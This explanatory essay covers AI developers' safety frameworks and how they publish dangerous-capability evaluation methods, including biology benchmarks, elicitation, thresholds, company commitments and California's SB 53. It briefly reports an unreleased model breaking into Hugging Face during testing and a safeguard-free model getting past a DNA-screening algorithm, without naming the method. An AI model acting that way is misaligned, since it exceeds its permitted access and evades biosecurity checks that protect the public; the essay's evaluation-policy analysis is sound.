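# Publishing evaluation methods in frontier AI safety frameworks

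## What safety frameworks are and what an evaluation method consists of

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results. Most of these policies cover the risks that a model will automate cyberattacks, take over the work of AI research, or help someone make biological weapons. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

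When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a second document, the model report (also called a system card or model card), which describes the tests run on that model and their results. A reader of both documents may still not know how the developer ran the tests, which makes it hard to tell what a score means.

### The first frameworks and the current count

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish such a framework. Four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42,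 Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number more than doubled during 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

That left eight of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, listed six with no framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

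The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller or updated frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. The index adds no companies to METR's list, so twelve is still the best count, though smaller developers outside the index may have published frameworks since. The bigger change is that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes.

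### How a test result leads to a decision

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each risk it tracks. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Someone then has to judge the results, and at OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group reviews them.

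OpenAI reported that the group had found o3 and o4-mini below High in all three tracked categories. With ChatGPT agent, a model that can act on a computer, OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That caution was defensible, but it makes the case awkward for an outside reader, because nobody could have worked out the decision from the threshold and the scores alone. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Before the release, OpenAI had said that it would open the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers first.

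The framework is a standing policy that applies to models that do not exist yet, while the model report covers one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) links the two in its table of contents, which separates the biology tests OpenAI used to assess High capability, those it used to assess Critical capability, and those it ran for information only. This shows readers which results could have changed the safeguards.

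Developers revise both documents on separate schedules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra report twice in late September 2026. One of these amendments noted updates to some of OpenAI's alignment evaluations and added the model's performance on the new versions. Citations of a method from either kind of document should therefore give the document's version or date.

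### One biology test from threat to decision

Dangerous-capability evaluations take several forms, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so that testers can compare results across models and over time. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for flaws or harmful abilities that nobody has listed in advance. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, usually in a controlled trial.

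Uplift studies come closest to testing the real concern, but they are slow and their results become outdated. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments for a construct. A 2026 model recommended the right ones. Benchmarks are easier to repeat, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that they are the only evaluations whose numerical results readers can easily compare across companies and over time.

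An evaluation method here means everything a reader needs to interpret a benchmark score. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a good example to follow through its stages because several developers and evaluators have reported scores on it.

An evaluation method starts with a threat. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, is that a model gives "novice" actors meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Evaluators can't test that directly, so they test a step towards it. Laboratory work with viruses often fails for reasons that take experience to spot, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can spot them. Its questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a VCT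 score measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not whether someone could carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

An evaluation method also includes its items, which for VCT are questions that virology experts wrote and reviewed. The Beam report lists 279 questions in the full benchmark, but its own results cover only the 107 that don't need images. SecureBio runs the full set and also has an updated version, VCT-v2, that is harder to pass by shortcuts. A "VCT score" can therefore refer to at least three different tests.

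A model's name may not identify which version was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants built on the same underlying model. One had OpenAI's biological classifiers (separate filters that block hazardous requests) switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set that customers get. The four variants on SecureBio's chart scored similarly on the VCT, between about 59% and 62%. Refusal rates varied much more on another test, in which the model tries to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The first variant with classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI sent an updated variant, which refused every request. A report that gave only the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have listed either refusal rate.

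Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error in this field. SecureBio took suggestions on elicitation from OpenAI but kept control of its own method. A footnote in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much the set-up can vary. It gives separate scores for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as a coding agent, and on the VCT that score was about 54%. Even careful elicitation shows only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the company's evaluations a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since more fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out behaviour that its tests did not.

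Evaluators must also grade the answers and decide how to score refusals. SecureBio reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out refused questions. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the rest correctly, its refusal-corrected score is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Counting refusals as wrong would give it 30%. The first score is about what the model knows, while the second is closer to what a user would get from it. On two of its other biology benchmarks, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions and did better than other models on the remainder. If a model tends to refuse the more hazardous questions, the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set, and the correction does not account for that.

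GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT. Readers need a comparison point, or baseline, to interpret that score, because they don't know how hard the questions are. Human experts with PhD-level training scored 21.6% on the full set (the Beam report gives 21.1% for the text questions alone). The model scored much higher, but there are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. First, SecureBio notes that experts in its baselines often answer only an assigned part of a benchmark, whereas the model answers all of it or refuses. Second, the threshold concerns how much the model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, not whether it outscores experts. The result is reasonable evidence that the model knows things a novice would need, but it would take an uplift study to measure how much better the novice would do in a laboratory.

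The last component is the decision rule, which turns the score into a conclusion. OpenAI's High threshold contains no number, so no particular VCT score triggers the safeguards. The advisory group has to weigh the VCT, or tests like it, along with the other evidence. METR found that only xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute considers the lack of numerical thresholds a weakness and wants companies to make their thresholds measurable. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its own framework, arguing that they leave room for different models and contexts while the understanding of these risks is still developing.

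Outsiders can check a numerical rule, but the number would come from one imperfect test, and a model could score above the VCT threshold without being any real help to a novice. A rule in words can take all the evidence into account, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it unless the company also explains its reasoning.

### Four things a developer can publish

A developer who promises to be open about its evaluations could be promising any of these:

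1. The decision rule, meaning the threshold and how test results bear on it. This is normally in the framework.
2. The description of the method: what the items test, which model variant took the test, and how the testers handled elicitation, grading and the baseline. Model reports carry some of this, and outside evaluators often put the rest in a technical report.
3. The results.
4. The test items themselves, with the code that runs and grades them.

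Developers sometimes publish one without the others. OpenAI published its threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability before it released GPT-6 Astra, and promised further details of its testing in the model report at launch. It is also common for companies to publish results without describing the evaluation. Epoch AI's main complaint about evaluations other than benchmarks is that companies give too little information for readers to know what the measured performance corresponds to. Benchmarks usually come with a few sample questions, which help a lot even when the rest stay private.

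Readers can partly assess a test from a description, without seeing its items. An example is Bio-Probe, a test in the GPT-6.2 report, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) covers by quoting OpenAI's description. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. From this description, a biologist can judge whether the task is sensible and object that 21 results is a small number. The results stay private, which the test requires because a model that had read them could recall the outcome.

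"Publishing methodology" usually means publishing the description. Senate Bill 53 requires a framework that "describes how" the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, and STREAM, a reporting standard for evaluations in model reports, covers what a description should contain. But arguments about openness often confuse the description with the test items and code. One objection is that publication would give dangerous material to the wrong people, and another is that models could train on the answers. These are serious objections to releasing 279 virology questions with an answer key, but weak ones to saying that there are 279 questions, that 172 of them need images, and that the grader left out refusals. The confusion also benefits developers, because a company can publish a good description and call its methods public even though nobody outside can rerun the test.

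The line between describing an evaluation and publishing its items is sometimes unclear. SecureBio reported that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards had reliably found a way past one commercial DNA-screening algorithm. In its summary, SecureBio described the method as known and inconvenient in practice but did not name it. A slightly fuller description would have come close to publishing the answer.

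## Why developers publish their evaluation methods

Developers and the researchers who read their reports give six reasons for publishing evaluation methods. Outsiders can find errors, other developers can copy what works, governments get evidence, defenders get time to prepare, the developer finds it harder to back out of a public promise, and publication can shape or satisfy regulation. A good description of the method, without the test items, is enough for most of these purposes.

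### Finding errors and sharing methods

In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an uplift study involving biology experts and students. GPT-4 gave them "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. OpenAI published the method as well as the result, writing that its evaluation work "would benefit from broader input" and that sharing methods could also help other researchers who study AI risk.

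Outside input is useful partly because evaluators are short of time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), which sets out the STREAM reporting standard, points out that in-house teams and outside evaluators often run and review these tests under intense pressure before a commercial release. This makes mistakes more likely. A reader with more time can catch some of them if the report explains what the testers did.

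One example is ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols. For its o3 model report, OpenAI changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who didn't know about it would compare o3's score with scores on the easier version, and could wrongly conclude from a lower score that o3 was a weaker model.

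Epoch AI reviewed eight companies' biology tests and found that, among benchmarks with a public description, even those designed to capture practical laboratory skills leave out many real-world complications. It couldn't assess most of the other tests this way because they had no public description, so the companies must find any errors in them themselves.

Developers learn from one another's publications. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped it choose which risks to track. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. But these are examples of companies copying policies, and there is less evidence that they copy test methods. OpenAI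 promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to share new benchmarks with the field, which would help. The best example of a shared test so far may be the Virology Capabilities Test, but it came from an outside organisation.

### Evidence for governments and time to prepare

McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation gives governments the evidence to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. Suppose a company reports that its model failed a biology test. The failure is a reason to leave the model unrestricted if the testers used a version without safeguards and tried hard to bring out its abilities, but not if the model simply refused the questions. A government can't tell which happened from the score alone.

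In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that model reports vary so widely in detail, they can create a false impression that some models are safer than others.

Anthropic had hoped that its test results would persuade other companies and governments to act once a model reached an important threshold, but by February 2026 it had concluded that this mostly hadn't happened. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Publishing the method of a weak test lets a government see the weakness before relying on the result, though it doesn't make the test stronger.

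One argument for publishing results is that they can warn people of a dangerous ability before it arrives, so that companies can build safeguards and others can speed up defensive technology. McCaslin and colleagues consider this especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer often can't reverse such a release. In its framework, OpenAI similarly promises to publish results to make the public more aware of what frontier models can do. But such a warning comes from a trend across several models, which readers can trust only if developers say when they have changed the test. STREAM also asks developers to predict how models will perform on the test in the near future.

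### Binding the company and shaping the law

Anthropic describes its framework as "an internal forcing function", meaning that a public commitment pushes staff to do the work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks and later led the redesign of Anthropic's, gives the fullest account of how this happens. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), giving his own views, he says that making models resistant to misuse needed help from people across the company, many of whom had other priorities. He says that because the goal was published, everyone knew the leadership wanted this done.

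Publishing a report on its safeguards made it harder for Anthropic to weaken them. When staff discussed changing the filters that block dangerous requests, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This is good evidence that publishing discourages developers from weakening their methods, although it comes from an insider and concerns safeguards rather than tests. The same pressure should apply to tests, since a team that has published its elicitation method would have to explain using a weaker one next time.

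A promise to take drastic action based on test results can also distort the tests. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company would have had to pause or slow development if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

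Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied commitment to pause, and some readers saw this as evidence that public promises do little to bind a company. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A promise to publish a method is probably more durable than a promise to pause,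 because the company gives up much less by keeping it and outsiders can easily check whether it was kept.

Anthropic hoped that voluntary policies would become industry standards or inform laws. Karnofsky explains that legislators find it much easier to require something developers already do. This seems to have happened in California. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It therefore made reporting mandatory.

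Voluntary publication did not prevent regulation in California, but may have helped keep it light. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain their methods but does not prescribe a standard for them. A company that wanted light regulation would have reason to like this result, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a desire for light regulation as a motive when explaining its framework. Anthropic also supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it.

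Developers now also publish to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI released a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains in force and includes practices that go beyond the law, so both documents are useful to a reader looking for OpenAI's methods.

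### What happened when medicine did this

Medicine has decades of experience with two similar reforms, CONSORT and advance registration. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist of what a report on a randomised trial should contain. Advance registration means that before a trial begins, researchers file a public plan that names the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked.

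Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded the trials between 1970 and 2012, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

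Registration could produce such a fall because researchers can no longer measure several things and then present whichever came out best as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials had a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their primary outcome. Those 12 could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to pick the primary outcome afterwards.

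However, this is a before-and-after comparison of a small number of trials. All the later trials were registered, so Kaplan and Irvin couldn't compare them with unregistered trials from the same years. They did test some other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo (60% before and 64% after), so the later treatments weren't being compared with existing drugs more often. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials, and journals were tightening their reporting rules around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the fall.

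Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from similar years give weaker and more mixed evidence. In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) drew on 322 trials and compared those that addressed the same medical question. Trials without advance registration tended to show larger benefits. The ratio between the two groups' results was 0.81 (1 would mean no difference), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the gap could be due to chance.

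*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones, though only 35 of its trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. Registration probably does reduce the share of favourable results, but by much less than the fall from 57% to 8%.

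The evidence on CONSORT is about whether reports became more complete. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised 50 evaluations that covered 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the checklist did better than journals that did not on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and the difference was statistically significant on five of those 25. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain properly how researchers had hidden upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients, whose advance knowledge of assignments is a common source of bias. There was no difference in how well the two groups described the treatment itself.

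None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the journals that endorsed CONSORT may simply have had better editors. Three of the review's five authors also lead the CONSORT group. But "endorsement" could mean only a recommendation in a journal's instructions to authors, so the review may understate what a strictly enforced checklist would achieve. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that nobody can prove a causal effect, and that reporting is still inadequate almost thirty years after the first version. Its new checklist has 30 items, including where to find the trial's plan and what the researchers changed after the trial began.

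### What carries over to AI evaluations

The problem that registration addresses also exists in AI testing, because a developer can run many tests on several variants of a model, with different prompts and tools, and decide afterwards which results matter. But while a drug company hopes to find an effect, an AI developer testing for a dangerous capability usually has reason to hope to find nothing, as Karnofsky's account suggests. If registration worked for AI tests, it should therefore lead to more findings of danger, whereas in medicine it seems to have led to fewer findings of benefit.

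OpenAI's framework says that its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores that OpenAI chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework doesn't give the scores, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI changed them after seeing the results. STREAM asks developers to say what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance.

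Enforcement is harder to carry over from medicine to AI. Medical journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but an AI developer publishes its own model report and needs no editor's approval. Even the journals' rule, which took effect in July 2005, had limited success. In a sample studied by Dechartres and colleagues, only 69 of the 133 trials (52%) known to have started after that date had been registered in advance. A voluntary rule for AI developers would probably do worse.

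A drug also stays the same throughout a years-long trial, while a developer may still be changing its model during a few weeks of testing. Any registered plan would have to allow for such changes, for example by letting developers amend it as long as they publish each amendment. Publishing a trial's full plan does little harm, but an AI test's items can leak into training data or contain dangerous details. CONSORT's approach of describing the method is therefore easier to apply to AI testing than its newer request that researchers share their data and code.

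### Publicity, selective disclosure and liability

Sceptics can argue that publication is mainly publicity. Model reports often look like scientific papers, as McCaslin and colleagues observe, but omit basic details of the method, so readers may trust them too much. Other industries have used research in this way. Tobacco companies promoted flawed studies for decades, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

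The usual reply is that those companies did harm by hiding or distorting evidence, which is an argument for more disclosure. The expert group whose report led to Senate Bill 53 used the tobacco example to make this point. Karnofsky adds that observers can compare companies' reports, which pressures companies with poor reports to improve them. He concedes that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces its reports to be good, and that the pressure depends on how worried people are about AI. Karnofsky's argument is a reasonable answer to the complaint that reports will be thin, but it is less reassuring about reports that are wrong because, as GovAI notes, even Anthropic's new reports rely largely on what the company says about itself.

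Companies also choose which results to publish. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers that reported only results for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. In tests of general ability, companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. A reporting standard can help with part of this by requiring every report to name the exact model version and the safeguards in use, so that readers can see when the important test is missing. It can't expose a test that the developer ran and never mentioned. To find such a test, outsiders would need a list of planned tests published in advance, or access to the company's records.

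The last objection is that legal liability will make companies write less. California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers may delete statements that could be found misleading. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which should protect an honest description of a method that later turns out to be flawed. It also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid liability by publishing nothing. They can still keep the summaries short, and the details of elicitation and grading would be easy to cut.

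## What companies have promised to publish and what the law requires

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit contain the most widely shared promise to publish. The twenty signatories promised to publish a framework and to be publicly transparent about how they assess severe risks, set thresholds and respond when a model reaches one. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

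The commitment doesn't specify what a company must publish about a test. A company would meet it with ten pages on elicitation, and might meet it with one sentence saying that it had tested the model. Each company's own framework is a better guide to what readers can expect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still appears to be in force, though OpenAI is rewriting it. The company announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons: OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

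Two weeks later, OpenAI gave Astra its most serious rating so far, Critical, under the existing framework, which it was already replacing. OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations for each risk it tracks, and its reasoning for deploying. It also promises any other decisive context, and information about safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise all of this.

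How much of the method this covers depends on whether "capability evaluations" means a description of each test or just its name and score. The framework does set a general standard for elicitation. Testers should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the testing should also account for fine-tuning. Readers can check a model report against this standard. For example, if a report shows that the tested version refused a third of the biology questions, the test fell short.

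Before each covered deployment, OpenAI also compiles a Capabilities Report containing the results of its automated tests and anything that should affect how people interpret them. The report would be very useful to outsiders, but OpenAI promises it only to its Safety Advisory Group. Employees can ask for a summary.

Anthropic has changed its promise more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company said it would release "key information" about the evaluation and deployment of its models, without sensitive details. This included its plans for current and future capability assessments and, whenever it deployed a model, summaries of its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards. If it didn't deploy a model publicly, it expected to share the evaluation details with the US government instead.

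A footnote went further, saying that Anthropic would, where possible, describe in advance the test results that would show a model needed more than its basic safeguards. This was a limited form of what medicine calls registration, and it would have let outsiders compare the eventual decision with the plan. But the phrases "where possible" and "key information" gave the company a lot of discretion.

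Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, replaces this with a list of contents for a new document, the Risk Report, which the company will publish every three to six months. Each report must cover:

- how Anthropic chooses which threats to assess, and what those threats are
- the capability and alignment evaluations of each model in scope, with their results
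- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed a threshold, and how much risk remains after safeguards
- why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk.

This is a clear improvement on "key information", because readers can check the list for omissions. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they pose significantly more risk of sabotage or of automating research than models in earlier reports. However, the company no longer promises to publish plans for future assessments, or to say which results would change its mind. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

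The list also doesn't mention elicitation, grading or baselines. Anthropic's promise to describe how it evaluates catastrophic risks could cover them, but a report that only named each test and gave its score would arguably comply.

A Risk Report doesn't accompany every release, so readers of a new model's results will often have only the model report. Version 3.4 doesn't specify what model reports must contain, but it requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.

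| Document | What the company promises to publish | Does it promise the method? | Does it promise results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Scope of testing, evaluations for each tracked risk, reasoning for deployment | Partly: a general elicitation standard, but no clear promise to describe each test | Yes, for major deployments |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | "Details" of its risk assessments, in model reports or elsewhere, at launch | Unclear: it doesn't define "details" | Yes |
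| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, no longer in force) | "Key information", including summaries of internal reports and plans for assessments | Partly: plans and, where possible, the results that would change the decision | Yes, in summary |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Reports with threats, evaluations, results, safeguards and reasoning | Partly: how it evaluates catastrophic risks in general | Yes, for each model in scope |

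### What other frameworks say about testing

The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI also fix parts of the evaluation method in advance. METR's December 2025 comparison shows that xAI's framework differs from the others.

| Company | How the framework states its thresholds | Commits to bringing out a model's full ability? | Says when or how often to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
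| Google DeepMind | In words: the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | In words: four levels, from low to critical | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | In words: capabilities that could cause severe risks to public safety | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | In words: how far a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Largely in numbers | No | No |

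xAI had the most precise thresholds of the five, but METR didn't find a commitment to full elicitation or to a testing schedule in its framework. That weakens the numbers, since a model can stay under a limit simply because the testers didn't try very hard.

A company that commits to eliciting a model's full ability is promising to test well, but that doesn't commit it to publishing how the testing went. To find out what one of these five companies has promised to publish about a particular model, readers need to check the publication clause in its current framework. METR's comparison may already be out of date for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index counts among the companies with fuller or updated frameworks. The laws described below set minimum requirements that apply regardless of a company's framework.

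### Whether to write the test into the framework

A company can define a threshold in its framework with a named test and a score, or it can describe the threshold in words and choose the tests for each model report.

xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose numbers. xAI's limit is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Magic's trigger is a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems. A model that scores higher is supposed to prompt a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations.

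Magic's rule is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the benchmark. But leading models had passed 50% by 2025, so that score no longer identifies an unusually capable model. It was also always a rough sign of danger, since a model can solve programming problems without being able to attack a well-defended network.

xAI's limit should last longer because it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its ability, and a better model doesn't automatically break it. But the result depends on which requests the testers choose and how hard they try to get around the refusals. It also depends on how many requests they make. Suppose a model would answer 6% of all restricted requests, which is over the limit. If the testers try 50 requests at random, the model passes as long as it answers no more than two, and the chance of that is about 42%. With a much larger sample, the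 chance would be small. Readers therefore need the sample size as well as the limit.

Magic's and xAI's policies were both on METR's list in December 2025. Magic's trigger has little practical value now, even if the company never withdrew it, and anyone citing xAI's limit should check it against the current version. xAI's wording was also weak, since the text METR quotes describes thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", without promising to use them.

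Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance and set figures such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024, the company replaced these with a requirement to make a convincing case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained in its change log that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

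These are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark into a policy that should last for years, but weaker reasons to keep the testing plan for the next model private. A company has to choose its tests before it runs them, and it could publish its choice then.

A threshold that uses numbers can still be hard to check. One way a model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is by helping to double the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, so doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic must also judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the change and whether progress is likely to accelerate further. It revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".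 Outsiders would struggle to check it without the company's internal data.

OpenAI has a similar threshold for Critical self-improvement. A model can reach it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The threshold is easy to understand, but again the company holds most of the evidence about whether a model has reached it.

Thresholds stated in words are harder to check, but they last longer. A threshold such as "meaningful" help for novices still applies after models score so high on any one benchmark that it no longer separates them.

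It would probably be best for companies to describe the threshold in words and set a standard for elicitation in the framework, then list the tests in the model report, along with the scores they had decided in advance to treat as warnings. OpenAI already chooses such scores for its automated tests, so it would only have to publish them. The scores could change with each model, and readers could still see whether the company had followed its own rule.

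### California

The companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in New York and the European Union as well as California, as GovAI notes.

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, the report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and doesn't have to mention any safety tests.

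Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, have to do more. In the text on AGORA, their reports must include summaries of:

1. their assessments of catastrophic risk under their framework
2. the results of those assessments
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part
4. other steps they took to follow the framework for that model.

A model report can contain all of this, so a company doesn't need a separate document. The law requires "summaries" but doesn't specify their length or require them to include the model version, the elicitation or the grading. It encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, but explicitly doesn't require them to.

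The law defines catastrophic risk more broadly than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm. The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A summary that covered only the framework's tests could therefore leave out risks that the law includes.

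Large developers must also comply with the framework they publish, and AGORA's text bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. This could turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. For example, if a company's framework said that every model report would describe elicitation, a report that left this out would break the law.

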